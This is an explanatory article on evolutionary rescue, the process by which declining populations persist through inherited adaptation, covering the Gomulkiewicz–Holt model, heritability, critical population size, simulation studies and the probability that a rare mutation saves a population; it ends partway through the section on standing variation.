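# Evolutionary rescue: when declining populations adapt fast enough to persist

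## What evolutionary rescue is

Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population that would otherwise have died out recovers through inherited adaptation. In experiments published in 2009, the biologists Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez put hundreds of yeast populations into salt concentrations that normally kill yeast. The smaller populations died out. Larger ones, which were more likely to contain a few resistant cells from the start, could shrink and then grow back, sometimes within 25 generations.

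Whether evolutionary rescue is welcome depends on the organism. A coral that adapts to warmer water before it disappears is a conservation success, while a tumour that adapts to chemotherapy may kill the patient. *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, a broad review of the theory by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, notes that the problem in medicine and agriculture is that rescue is too likely, while in conservation it seems too unlikely.

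### Absolute and relative fitness

Biologists use the word "fitness" for two quantities, and understanding rescue requires distinguishing them. Absolute fitness is the average number of surviving offspring per individual, counted so that 1 means exact replacement. Below 1, the population shrinks, and the fraction it loses each generation is its decline rate, so an absolute fitness of 0.9 means a decline rate of 0.1. Relative fitness is how well one type reproduces compared with the other types in the same population. Bell (2017) explains in *Evolutionary Rescue* that ecologists built their field on absolute fitness, which determines how many organisms there are, while evolutionary biologists built theirs on relative fitness, which determines what kinds they are.

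A type can become more common in a population even as its own numbers fall. Imagine that a sudden environmental change leaves a population of 1,000 with two types. Type A has 960 members and an absolute fitness of 0.5, while type B has 40 members and an absolute fitness of 0.9. B reproduces 1.8 times as well as A, an enormous advantage, so it rises from 4 per cent of the population to 30 per cent after four generations and 94 per cent after ten. By then, only 15 individuals are left. If B's absolute fitness were 1.2 instead, its numbers would grow by 20 per cent each generation, and the population would eventually start growing again.

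| Generation | Type A (fitness 0.5) | Type B at fitness 0.9 | Total | Type B at fitness 1.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 | 40 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 240 | 32 | 272 | 58 | 298 |
| 4 | 60 | 26 | 86 | 83 | 143 |
| 6 | 15 | 21 | 36 | 119 | 134 |
| 8 | 4 | 17 | 21 | 172 | 176 |
| 10 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 248 | 249 |
| 18 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1,065 | 1,065 |

Selection favours B in both versions, but it saves the population only in the second. In the first, a population made up entirely of type A would die out after about ten generations, and the presence of B extends that to about 36. Bell makes the general point that selection continues at full strength in a shrinking population and may prolong its life, but the population still dies out if its best type cannot replace itself.

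In *Evolutionary rescue*, a review that compares conservation with medicine, Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014) therefore call a genetic variant "resistant" only if it can grow in conditions where its ancestor declines. A variant that declines more slowly than its ancestor does not qualify.

### The U-shaped curve

The total population, shown in the last column of the table, falls and then rises because it is the sum of type A, which declines throughout, and type B, which grows throughout. The total reaches its lowest point, about 130, in the fifth generation, around the time that B passes 71 per cent of the population and average absolute fitness rises above 1. Someone who tracked only the total would see four or five generations of decline and no sign of recovery, although B, the type that ends the decline, has been growing since the start.

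Most traits vary smoothly around an average rather than falling into two types. Body size and heat tolerance, for example, usually depend on many genes, each with a small effect. A change in the environment leaves a gap, called maladaptation, between the population's average trait and the trait that would do best in the new conditions. As selection closes this gap, average fitness rises, so the decline slows, stops and reverses, and population size again follows a U-shaped curve.

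How fast the gap closes depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on and that can therefore respond to selection. Suppose only the more heat-tolerant lizards in a population breed, and on average they can stand 2°C more than the population as a whole. If heritability is 0.75, their offspring will average 1.5°C above the old average. If it is 0.25, they will average 0.5°C above it. If it is zero, they will return to the old average, no matter how many lizards the heat kills.

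### Where the useful variants come from

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects an organism's traits, and its different versions are called alleles. A mutation is a change in the DNA, and it creates a new allele. A rescue mutation is one that raises its carriers' absolute fitness above 1 in the new environment, as type B's did in the second version of the example.

Such an allele may already be part of the population's standing variation, the inherited differences present before the environment changes. It may have been useless or even slightly harmful until then. If the allele is not already present, it has to arise by new mutation while the population is declining. Orr and Unckless (2014) worked out the chance of rescue by either route in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*. According to Bell, a population that has to wait for a new mutation falls to a lower size before it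 starts growing again, and recovers later.

That wait is far longer for some organisms than for others. Alexander and colleagues put the mutation rate of plants and animals at very roughly one in 100 million per letter of DNA per generation. For HIV the figure is about three in 100,000 per letter each time the virus copies itself, and an untreated patient carries so much virus that any given single-letter change should arise many times a day. One such change is often enough to make the virus resistant to a single drug. A population of a few hundred endangered mammals produces far fewer new mutations, so it must rely mostly on the variation it already carries.

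Chance is a second handicap for small populations. An absolute fitness of 1.2 means that individuals leave an average of 1.2 surviving offspring, but the number varies between individuals. If that variation is purely random (a Poisson distribution), an individual has a 30 per cent chance of leaving none. The chance that two such individuals both leave none is about 9 per cent, and for a hundred it is practically zero. A small enough population can therefore die out even if all its members are well adapted.

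The critical population size (Nc) is the size below which chance events of this kind make extinction likely. Holt and Gomulkiewicz, in *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments*, draw it as a horizontal line across the U-shaped curve of population size over time. One population starts large, adapts quickly and begins to recover before it reaches the line. Another starts smaller, adapts more slowly and spends some time below the line, and it recovers only if it is lucky. The line is a simplification, since the risk of extinction rises gradually as numbers fall, but it is useful for asking whether a population will adapt before it becomes dangerously small.

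### Recoveries that are something else

A population can come back from a crash without adapting at all, and a graph of its numbers may look much the same.

The simplest way for a declining population to persist is immigration from a healthier one, which can keep numbers up even where deaths always exceed births. Ecologists call such a place a sink, and its population disappears once immigration stops.

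Newcomers also bring genes. Conservation managers sometimes move animals from a diverse population into a small, inbred one to improve the health of the next generation, a practice known as genetic rescue. Yamamichi and Miner (2015), in *Indirect evolutionary rescue*, treat this as a special case of evolutionary rescue in which the helpful alleles arrive with immigrants. Other biologists use "evolutionary rescue" only for adaptation from a population's own variation. If the imported genes only mask the harmful mutations that inbreeding has exposed, the population regains its former health without adapting to anything new. But when the genes include an allele for heat tolerance, and selection spreads it through a population that is dying of heat, the process is the same as in the table, except that type B came from outside.

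Plasticity is a change in an organism's traits in response to its surroundings, without genetic change. For example, people who spend weeks at high altitude make more red blood cells, but their children do not inherit the extra cells. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, place the plastic response in the first generation or so after the environment changes, before the slower genetic response. A helpful plastic response reduces the initial decline and gives selection more time to work, while an unhelpful one makes the decline steeper. Plasticity is not fully separate from genetic change, because the capacity to respond is itself partly inherited and can evolve. Chevin and Bridle count the rapid evolution of plasticity as one way rescue can happen.

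The stress may also end, as when a drought breaks or a pollutant washes away. Sometimes the decline itself removes the cause. Uecker and colleagues discuss a case in which a parasite reduces its host's numbers so much that the parasite can no longer spread well. The host then rebounds with no more resistance than it had before.

If a dose of antibiotic kills every susceptible bacterium at once, any resistant cells already present can multiply because their competitors are gone. Bell classes this as an ecological expansion, not as evolution by natural selection. This distinction seems slight, because killing all the susceptible cells and sparing the resistant ones is about as strong as selection can get, and the population that grows back differs genetically from the one that declined.

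### What a claim of rescue has to show

Anyone who claims that evolution rescued a population has to show that the environmental change caused the decline, that inherited adaptation took place during the decline, and that this adaptation caused the recovery.

Bacteria in a laboratory can meet all three tests. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer and colleagues (2013) exposed many separate bacterial populations to lethal doses of streptomycin. Some declined steadily and died out after 30 to 53 hours. Others declined for the first 20 to 30 hours and then grew again with the antibiotic still present. Of the populations that survived, 96.8 per cent were resistant at the end, while 96.4 per cent of those that died out were still sensitive when last sampled. Resistance and survival go together so closely, across so many populations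 under the same treatment, that it is hard to see what else could explain the recoveries. The few exceptions are consistent with the theory, since a population can acquire resistance too late, or in too few cells, to avoid dying out by chance.

The third test is the hardest to apply outside the laboratory because it requires knowing what would have happened without evolution, and a wild population has only one history. Uecker and colleagues point out that even "without evolution" needs a definition. A modeller can set the mutation rate to zero, or make offspring traits independent of their parents' traits. An experimenter can restock each generation from an unexposed supply, so that no inherited change builds up. These comparisons may give different results.

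Extinction without evolution is not always certain, and when it isn't, even a perfect comparison yields only probabilities. Uecker and colleagues imagine 100 populations that can evolve, of which 90 survive, and 100 matching populations that cannot, of which 60 survive. Evolution has raised survival by 30 percentage points and saved three-quarters of the populations that would otherwise have died (30 out of 40). If 40 and 10 survive instead, the gain is still 30 points, but evolution has saved only a third of the populations that would have died (30 out of 90). Both calculations assume that evolution never kills off a population that would otherwise have survived, although it can. In both examples, no one can tell which of the surviving populations adaptation saved.

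Slow environmental change also complicates the first test. When conditions worsen gradually, a population may adapt so promptly that its numbers hardly dip. Uecker and colleagues count that as rescue too. In such cases, evidence that the population would have declined without adapting has to come from a model or from a comparison population that could not evolve.

### How the idea developed

Robert Holt, an ecologist, and Richard Gomulkiewicz, a mathematical population geneticist, began working together at the University of Kansas in the early 1990s. Among other questions, they asked why species so frequently fail to adapt when their habitat changes, even though they often have plenty of genetic variation. They proposed that a population may die out before it can adapt. Gomulkiewicz and Holt (1995), in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?*, modeled this idea for a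 closed population after a sudden change in its environment. Other theorists in the 1990s, prompted by growing awareness of climate change, studied populations whose environment keeps changing.

Accounts differ on who named the process. Chevin and Bridle credit the 1995 paper with the term, as do Uecker and colleagues. Holt says the same in the second review, which he co-authored. Alexander and colleagues instead cite a later article by Gonzalez and others for the name, though this may reflect where they found the term more than a disagreement about who used it first.

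The mathematics of evolutionary rescue is older than the name. Uecker and colleagues trace it to the 1943 experiments of Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who grew many bacterial cultures, exposed them to a lethal attack and counted the resistant colonies on each plate. Theorists would now call the fraction of plates with at least one colony the probability of rescue. In 1966 Nissen-Meyer calculated the chance that bacteria evolve resistance during antibiotic treatment. Hardly anyone cited the article, and rescue theorists later developed much the same approach independently.

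That neglect was typical. Direct laboratory tests of rescue theory became more common after the yeast experiments of 2009, but theorists who studied endangered species and those who studied drug resistance still worked largely apart. Alexander and colleagues took eight influential theoretical papers from each side and mapped all the papers that cited them. Researchers who studied cancer, viruses and bacteria were much better connected with one another than with conservation researchers. Bell suspected that research on pesticides and herbicides formed a third separate group.

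## The Gomulkiewicz–Holt model of a population after a sudden change

*When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (Gomulkiewicz and Holt, 1995) models the simplest case in which a declining population might adapt fast enough to persist. The population has lived in a stable environment long enough to be well adapted to it, and no individuals enter or leave. The environment then changes once, within a single generation, and stays that way. The average individual is now so poorly adapted that mean absolute fitness drops below 1 and the population starts to shrink.

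The model tracks the number of individuals, N, and the maladaptation, d, from one generation to the next. Generations do not overlap, as in annual plants, and population density does not affect survival or reproduction.

### From one individual's fitness to the average

Each individual has one trait that matters for fitness, such as heat tolerance, and many genes contribute to it. If the scale is set so that the best value in the new environment is zero, an individual with trait value z has fitness

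W(z) = Wmax × exp(−z²/2w)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Plotted against z, this is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. An individual exactly at the optimum has fitness Wmax, which must be above 1 or no amount of adaptation could save the population. The constant w sets the width of the bell. With w = 19, which is fairly forgiving, an individual 4.4 units from the optimum still has about 60 per cent of the maximum fitness.

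The trait values in the population also follow a bell curve, with average d and variance P. Averaging fitness over all individuals gives

mean fitness = Ŵ × exp(−d²/[2(w + P)]), where Ŵ = Wmax × √(w/(w + P))

Ŵ is the mean fitness once the average trait has reached the optimum. It is slightly lower than Wmax because most individuals still deviate from the optimum. Geneticists call this reduction the variance load. With w = 19 and P = 1, the load is about 2.5 per cent, so a Ŵ of 1.1 corresponds to a Wmax of about 1.13.

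Each generation's numbers are the previous generation's numbers multiplied by mean fitness:

Nₜ₊₁ = (mean fitness in generation t) × Nₜ

### How quickly the gap closes

The average trait responds to selection as it did in the heat-tolerant lizards, with heritability now written h². In this model, individuals nearer the optimum leave more offspring. Weighted by the number of offspring they leave, the parents average closer to the optimum than the whole population does, by a fraction P/(w + P) of the gap. The offspring keep a share h² of that gain, so

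dₜ₊₁ = k × dₜ, where k = [w + (1 − h²)P]/(w + P)

Holt and Gomulkiewicz describe k as a measure of evolutionary inertia. With w = 19 and P = 1, the parents average 5 per cent closer to the optimum. If h² is 0.5, their offspring average 2.5 per cent closer, and k is 0.975. If h² is zero, k is 1 and the gap never closes. The adaptation rate, a, is 1 − k, or h²P/(w + P).

Selection removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the population's average trait and the optimum each generation. After t generations the gap is kᵗ × d₀, where d₀ is the gap just after the change and k is the fraction that remains after each generation. The average trait moves fastest at the start, when the gap is largest, and never quite reaches the optimum.

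A narrower fitness curve (smaller w) speeds up adaptation because fitness differs more between individuals with different trait values, but any given gap between the mean trait and the optimum also lowers the population's mean fitness more.

### Why the numbers never reach zero

The equation for N repeatedly multiplies one positive number by another, so N can become extremely small but never zero. A population of 1,000 might fall to 0.001 of an individual and then grow back to thousands once mean fitness passed 1. In these equations, every population with some heritability and a Ŵ above 1 eventually recovers.

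Real populations consist of whole individuals and can die out, so Gomulkiewicz and Holt added a critical population size, Nc, and asked whether the population would ever fall below it. Gomulkiewicz and Houle (2009), in *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution*, call such a threshold an artifice. It stands in for several dangers of small numbers, including inbreeding, difficulty finding a mate, and chance variation in births and deaths. The equations do not change when N crosses Nc, and the user of the model has to choose the value of Nc.

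### The timing and depth of the trough

Numbers stop falling when mean fitness returns to 1. Setting the formula for mean fitness equal to 1 gives the gap at which that happens:

d* = √(2(w + P) × ln Ŵ)

where ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp. Since the gap shrinks by a factor k each generation, the time from d₀ to d* is

t* = ln(d₀/d*)/(−ln k)

The size of the population at any time is the starting size multiplied by the mean fitness of every generation so far. Multiplying exponentials amounts to adding their exponents, which gives

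Nₜ = N₀ × Ŵᵗ × exp(−d₀²(1 − k²ᵗ)/[2(w + P)(1 − k²)])

The factor Ŵᵗ is the growth the population would have had if its average had been at the optimum all along. The last factor is the accumulated cost of maladaptation. At the trough the expression simplifies. If W₀ is mean fitness just after the change and Nmin is the lowest size, then

ln(N₀/Nmin) = (−ln W₀)/(1 − k²) − t* × ln Ŵ

In this worked example, w = 19, P = 1, Ŵ = 1.1 and the starting fitness is 0.7. The population loses 30 per cent of its members in the first generation, and even with its average at the optimum it could grow by only 10 per cent per generation. The starting gap is 4.25 standard deviations of the trait, a very large shift. Growth resumes once the gap has shrunk to 1.95 standard deviations. The table compares two populations of 100,000 that differ only in heritability.

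| Generation | Mean fitness, h² = 0.5 | Numbers, h² = 0.5 | Mean fitness, h² = 0.25 | Numbers, h² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 100,000 | 0.70 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 6,830 | 0.77 | 4,530 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 1,980 | 0.84 | 506 |
| 31 | 1.00 | 1,360 | 0.89 | 101 |
| 40 | 1.04 | 1,600 | 0.93 | 44 |
| 62 | 1.08 | 5,790 | 1.00 | 21 |
| 80 | 1.09 | 25,400 | 1.04 | 29 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 154,000 | 1.06 | 75 |

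With a heritability of 0.5, the population reaches its lowest point after about 31 generations, at about 1.4 per cent of its starting size. With a heritability of 0.25, it does so after about 62 generations, at about 0.02 per cent. Halving heritability doubles the time to the lowest point and roughly squares the surviving fraction, because the logarithm of the loss roughly doubles; 1.4 per cent of 1.4 per cent is about 0.02 per cent.

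If Nc is 100, the first population never comes near it. The second drops below it in generation 32 and stays there for more than 70 generations. Although it eventually recovers in the model, a real population would probably have gone extinct. To stay above 100 throughout, the first population would have to start with about 7,300 individuals and the second with about 470,000.

### How fast is fast enough

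No single ratio of adaptation speed to decline rate separates the populations that survive from those that don't. A cruder calculation, which does not come from the 1995 paper, shows why.

Growth is measured here as the natural logarithm of mean fitness, so zero means exact replacement. It is assumed to start at −r and rise by a constant amount v each generation. For mild declines, r is close to the fraction of the population lost per generation, so a 10 per cent loss gives an r of 0.105. The difference grows as declines get steeper, and a 30 per cent loss gives an r of 0.36.

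Growth reaches zero after r/v generations. Over that time it averages −r/2, so the cumulative loss is r/v times r/2, or r²/(2v). This is the logarithm of N₀/Nmin, and the population stays above its critical size if

r²/(2v) < ln(N₀/Nc)

The decline rate is squared because a faster decline removes more of the population each generation and also takes longer for adaptation to stop. If the decline rate doubles, adaptation must be four times as fast to leave the same fraction of the population. With r = 0.1 and v = 0.001, the decline lasts 100 generations and leaves 0.7 per cent of the population. With r = 0.2 and the same v, it lasts 200 generations and leaves about one individual in 485 million. For 0.7 per cent to survive at this higher decline rate, v must rise to 0.004.

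Rearranging the condition gives a deadline for adaptation. A population that did not adapt would fall to Nc after ln(N₀/Nc)/r generations, and one that adapts steadily must stop declining within twice that time. The table gives this deadline in generations.

| r | N₀ = 10 × Nc | N₀ = 1,000 × Nc | N₀ = 100,000 × Nc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 138 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 69 | 115 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 35 | 58 |

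The minimum ratio of v to r depends on how steep the decline is and how far the population starts above its critical size. For a population that starts at 1,000 times its critical size, v must be at least 0.7 per cent of r if r is 0.1, but 2.9 per cent if r is 0.4. Increasing the starting size has a limited effect, because each hundredfold increase adds only the same fixed number of generations.

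These deadlines are in generations, not years. Draghi, McGlothlin and Kindsvater (2024), in *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution*, simulated populations whose generations grew longer or shorter under stress, depending on whether maladaptation mainly reduced births or increased deaths. These changes in generation length strongly affected survival under gradual environmental change, but had no significant effect on the largest instantaneous shift the populations could survive. This makes sense if longer generations slow decline and adaptation by the same factor.

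A model of a real plant population provides a check on the shortcut. *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population* starts with 200 plants whose mean fitness falls to 0.88 when snow melts early. Without evolution, fewer than two plants would be left by the 38th generation, and the population would die out because the species cannot fertilise itself. With constant selection on one leaf trait and a heritability of 0.10, the population falls to about 20 around generation 39 and then grows. The shortcut, with r = 0.128 and 39 generations until the decline stops, gives a minimum of about 17. When the model also included chance births and deaths, 4 of 10 simulated populations died out within 75 generations. Ten runs are too few to estimate the extinction risk precisely, but they show that a population expected to fall to about 20 plants can die out by chance.

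The shortcut is less accurate for the Gomulkiewicz–Holt model because v is not constant. In the worked example with h² = 0.5, growth improves by 0.022 in the first generation but by only 0.005 per generation near the trough. With v averaged over the whole decline, the shortcut gives a trough of 0.4 per cent, whereas the model gives 1.4 per cent. The model's trough is higher because most of the improvement comes early, when it prevents the most losses.

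A second difference also favours the population. A larger environmental shift makes the decline steeper but also strengthens selection, so v rises along with r. If the starting fitness in the example is 0.49 instead of 0.7, r doubles, but at the same heritability the logarithm of the loss becomes about 2.4 times as large instead of four times. The loss is still disastrous, with a trough at 0.003 per cent of the starting size. Even a heritability of 1, the highest possible, would raise the trough only to about 0.5 per cent, lower than after the milder shift with a heritability of 0.5.

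### How large a shift a population can survive

Gomulkiewicz and Houle argue that a declining population with too little heritable variation may run out of time to adapt, and so fail to persist just as it would with no variation. Geneticists often treat low variation as a limit only on the speed of evolution, reasoning that a population with any variation can evolve as far as selection pushes it, given enough time.

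Gomulkiewicz and Houle derived two limits for a single abrupt change. The stricter one requires that the population never shrink, so the initial gap can be no larger than d*. To apply this limit, they took rough median values from published studies of natural selection, in which w + P was about 6.5 times P and the average population stood 0.8 standard deviations from its optimum. They then asked what it would take to evolve by 2.6 standard deviations, which the biologist Ernst Mayr had proposed as the minimum difference for naming a subspecies. A population with those median values could evolve that far in response to one shift without declining only if it were initially growing by at least 60 per cent per generation.

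The other limit allows a temporary decline as long as the population stays above the critical size, Nc. Solving the trough equation for heritability gives the lowest value that meets this condition. In the worked example, a population that starts at 1,000 times Nc needs a heritability of about 0.31. One that starts at 100 times Nc needs about 0.47, and one that starts at 10 times Nc needs 0.96, which hardly any trait could reach.

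Gomulkiewicz and Houle report that heritabilities of traits related to fitness average about 0.2 to 0.3 in wild and laboratory populations, and that almost 20 per cent of the estimates are below 0.1. At 0.1, the population in the example would have to start at more than a billion times its critical size. The example makes rescue harder than usual, however, because its wide fitness curve makes selection weak. With w + P at the more typical 6.5, selection closes the gap about three times as fast. For the same starting fitness of 0.7 and the same Ŵ, a heritability of 0.1 would be enough for a population that starts at about 1,000 times Nc.

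The heritability of a single trait can also overstate a population's ability to adapt. Selection usually acts on several traits together, and the genes that improve one may worsen another. A population may have plenty of variation in both survival and number of offspring, yet almost none that would raise both at once. Gomulkiewicz and Houle extend their limits to such combinations of traits, and a population is most vulnerable when selection favours the combination with the least heritable variation.

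Gomulkiewicz and Holt expect their formulas to be too optimistic, because they leave out chance and assume that heritable variation stays constant while the population collapses.

### When heritability falls with numbers

Constant heritability is the most doubtful assumption in the 1995 model. Small populations tend to lose genetic variation through inbreeding and genetic drift, the random changes in allele frequencies that come from having few parents. If adaptation depends on this variation, a shrinking population might adapt more and more slowly just when it needs to adapt faster.

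Barfield and Holt (2016), in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, explored this by making heritability depend directly on numbers:

h² = h²max × N/(N + N₀.₅)

Here h²max is the heritability of a very large population, and N₀.₅ is the population size at which heritability has dropped to half of h²max. The rest of the 1995 model was unchanged. With h²max at 0.5 and 1,000 individuals at the start, populations recovered when N₀.₅ was 50 or 60 but dwindled towards zero when it was 70 or 80.

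The starting size had an equally sharp effect. With N₀.₅ at 60, a population of 1,000 recovered and one of 700 did not, although their initial heritabilities were almost identical, at about 0.47 and 0.46. The smaller population adapted slightly more slowly, so it shrank slightly further, which reduced its heritability again, and the difference kept growing.

In the original model, the smaller population would always recover eventually if not for the added threshold Nc. In the modified model, it can fail to recover even without the threshold, because mean fitness rises by less each generation and can level off below 1. If mean fitness reaches 1 first, the feedback reverses, and population size, heritability and the speed of adaptation all increase together.

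Barfield and Holt call this a heuristic exercise because genetic variation does not follow population size so closely. Drift and selection take generations to remove alleles, and a crash may be over by then.

### Simulations that follow every individual

Barfield and Holt also ran simulations without that assumption, tracking each individual and its genes. Each individual's trait was the sum of its alleles' effects plus a random environmental component, and the trait determined its chance of surviving to breed. Alleles could mutate, and parents passed them on at random. Each population first spent 1,000 generations in a constant environment so that its genetic variation could settle, and then the optimum jumped. A population went extinct when no individuals were left, so the model no longer needed an extinction threshold.

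The results supported the main predictions of the 1995 model. Survival became less likely as the jump grew, but only once the jump was large enough to push mean fitness below 1. Larger populations could survive larger jumps, but the advantage was roughly logarithmic, so going from 64 breeding adults to 256 helped about as much as going from 256 to 1,024. Starting size likewise enters the simple condition above only through ln(N₀/Nc).

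In two sets of these simulations, Barfield and Holt recorded when the populations died out. None died out in the first few generations, while numbers were still high. More than half of the extinctions had happened by generation 15, and more than 90 per cent by generation 23. No population died out after generation 120, although the runs continued to generation 1,000. A population that survives the period of low numbers after a one-off change is therefore fairly safe.

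Barfield and Holt then asked how much survival depended on the genes a population had when the change came. They prepared 100 starting populations under identical rules, copied each one 100 times and subjected every copy to the same change. Overall, 44.4 per cent of the 10,000 copies survived, but the survival rate was 3 per cent for one starting population and 98 per cent for another. The standard deviation of survival rates across the starting populations was 24 percentage points, compared with about 5 expected from chance alone.

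This range is striking because the starting populations had the same size limit, mutation rate and history, and differed only in which alleles chance had preserved over the previous 1,000 generations. Someone who knew all the simulation's settings but not the populations' genes could have predicted only that survival was slightly less likely than not.

Genetic measures helped to predict survival. A population's average genetic value for the trait accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in survival rates, and its genetic variance for 53 per cent. The best predictor, the average plus two standard deviations, accounted for 68 per cent. It describes the population's most extreme members on the side towards the new optimum, whose alleles are the raw material for recovery. But most starting populations had some copies that survived and some that did not, so even perfect genetic knowledge would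 have left the fate of any one copy uncertain.

The simulations also contradicted the assumption that heritability falls as a population shrinks. In one set of runs, heritability started low, at about 0.07, and rose during the decline, probably because alleles that were rare before the change became useful and spread. A trait varies most when both alternative alleles are common, so the spread of a rare allele increases variation at first and reduces it only later, as the allele takes over.

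With a mutation rate ten times higher, heritability started at about 0.26 and barely rose before falling. In the populations that later died out, it held steady for about five generations and then dropped. So populations do lose variation, but after a delay, and one that adapts quickly may be growing again before the loss matters much.

### Crowding and the extinction vortex

The 1995 model also leaves out competition. In most real populations, individuals do worse when more of them share food or space. In *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, Nordstrom, Hufbauer and colleagues (2023) simulated crowding and changing genetic variation together and compared the results with the 1995 equations.

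Their populations started with 100 or 20 individuals and with high or low genetic diversity. The new environment reduced mean fitness to roughly 0.65 before any effect of crowding. They counted a population as rescued if its expected number of offspring per individual stayed above 1 for three consecutive generations. They ran each combination of size and diversity 1,000 times, for up to 50 generations.

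| Starting population | Rescued without crowding | Rescued with crowding |
|---|---|---|
| 100, high diversity | 92% | 71% |
| 100, low diversity | 69% | 41% |
| 20, high diversity | 44% | 36% |
| 20, low diversity | 24% | 16% |

Crowding hurt the larger populations most. They were closer to the number the habitat could support, so competition made their initial decline steeper and reduced the advantage of starting large. In the diverse populations of 100, crowding raised the odds of extinction fivefold.

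By contrast, Bell argues that competition should help a stressed population because the survivors have more room as numbers fall. He also notes that theorists have reached inconsistent results, perhaps because they model competition differently. The two views seem compatible. Nordstrom and colleagues gave crowded and uncrowded populations the same fitness at very low numbers, so competition could only reduce growth. But if competition normally keeps a population from reproducing at full capacity, a crash lets the survivors reproduce more.

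Without crowding, the simulated populations ended up larger than the 1995 equations predicted, even though they lost genetic variation that the equations assume they keep. Losing variation reduced the variance load, because individuals clustered more tightly around the average and fewer were badly adapted once that average was near the optimum. The fitness curve in these simulations was much narrower than in the worked example, and the load was about 12 per cent for the more diverse populations, compared with 2.5 per cent in that example. With crowding, the populations fell to lower numbers, where drift fixed harmful alleles as well as useful ones, and they ended up slightly smaller than predicted.

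In the populations that died out, small numbers led to a loss of genetic variation, which slowed adaptation and kept numbers small. Conservation biologists call this feedback an extinction vortex. In the last generation before extinction, these populations lost an average of 17 per cent of their remaining heritable variation, and by then adaptation had practically stopped.

Populations could still die out after passing the point where growth resumes. Among those that met the test for rescue, 4 per cent of the large, diverse and uncrowded populations died out later in the run, compared with 39 per cent of the small, less diverse and crowded ones.

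### Many genes or few

All the equations above assume that the distribution of trait values stays bell-shaped, which is reasonable if many genes each contribute a little. Gomulkiewicz and Holt also analysed a single-gene version. Chevin and Bridle count the contrast between the two versions among the paper's main results, because the chance of rescue depends on how genetic variation is distributed among genes as well as on how much there is.

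Simulations from 2026 show the limits of assuming that many genes control a trait. *Polygenic and monogenic adaptation drive evolutionary rescue* used real genetic variation from thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, with one to 1,000 variants controlling a trait. After small and moderate shifts, populations were more likely to survive if many variants controlled the trait. After extreme shifts, populations with many variants died out predictably, while a trait controlled by one variant occasionally produced a single winning type that saved the population.

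## The chance that a rare mutation saves the population

When a population's survival depends on one variant of large effect, the outcome rests on the fate of the few individuals that carry it. The Gomulkiewicz–Holt model tracks only averages, so it cannot be used to calculate the probability that a rare mutant appears in time and survives.

Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, calculated the chance of rescue for a single gene with two alleles. Each individual carries one copy of the gene, as bacteria do. After a sudden environmental change, the wild type (the ordinary form) has an absolute fitness of 1 − r. The rescue mutation multiplies fitness by 1 + s, giving its carriers an absolute fitness of (1 − r)(1 + s), or roughly 1 + s − r when both numbers are small. The mutation can save the population only if s is greater than r. The model has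 no critical population size, and a population goes extinct when its last member dies.

### From mutants to the odds of rescue

The calculation starts with the number of mutants that appear before the population dies out. Suppose the population starts with N₀ members and shrinks by a fraction r each generation, and each newborn has a chance u of carrying the new mutation. About N₀u mutants appear in the first generation, N₀u(1 − r) in the next, N₀u(1 − r)² in the one after, and so on, for a total of N₀u/r. If u is one in a million, r is 0.05 and N₀ is 100,000, the population produces about two million individuals before it dies out, and two of them should be mutants.

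Most mutants leave no lasting line of descendants, even though their fitness is above 1. Let p be the chance that a mutant's line survives, and let the mutant leave an average of 1 + g offspring, with purely random (Poisson) variation. The line dies out only if every offspring's line does, which gives

1 − p = exp[−(1 + g)p]

For small g, the solution is close to p = 2g. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived this rule in 1927 for a population of stable size, where g is simply s. In a shrinking population g is s − r, so the chance is about 2(s − r). With s at 0.1, each mutant in the example has about a 10 per cent chance. (The exact solution is 9.4 per cent.)

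The population survives if at least one mutant succeeds. With N₀u/r mutants on average, each with a chance of 2(s − r), the probability is

P(new) = 1 − exp[−2N₀u(s − r)/r]

| Starting population | Mutants expected | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 86% |

For a 95 per cent chance, the population would have to start with about 1.5 million members.

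The decline rate r appears twice in the formula, because a faster decline leaves fewer individuals to mutate and makes each mutant less likely to survive. With 100,000 individuals and s still at 0.1, the chance of rescue is 45 per cent if r is 0.025, 18 per cent if r is 0.05 and 5 per cent if r is 0.08. The chance depends on the supply of mutations multiplied by the ratio of the mutant's growth rate to the wild type's decline rate, (s − r)/r.

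The number of new mutants falls in proportion to the population, so half of all successful mutations arise before the population has halved, which takes about 14 generations in the example.

Population size and mutation rate appear only as the product N₀u, so a tenfold increase in either has the same effect. Rescue is also more likely if several genes could each supply a rescue mutation. Ten equivalent genes, each with a 2 per cent chance of saving the population, give a combined chance of 18 per cent. In animals and plants with two copies of each gene, N₀ becomes 2N₀ if one copy of the allele is enough to help its carrier.

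Orr and Unckless checked the formula against simulations that included all the chance variation in births and deaths, and it matched well for moderate values of s. They also simulated two kinds of crowding, and both lowered the odds of rescue. Most mutations arise early, while the population is still large, and crowding at that stage slows the mutants' growth when they are rare and most likely to disappear. Theorists still use the same method to calculate the probability of rescue. *Evolutionary rescue of bacterial populations by heterozygosity on multicopy plasmids*, for example, applies it to genes on small rings of DNA that bacteria carry in several copies.

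### Alleles that were already there

If a fraction p₀ of the population carries the rescue allele when the environment changes, there are N₀p₀ copies. Each again has a chance of about 2(s − r), so

P(standing) = 1 − exp[−2N₀p₀(s − r)]

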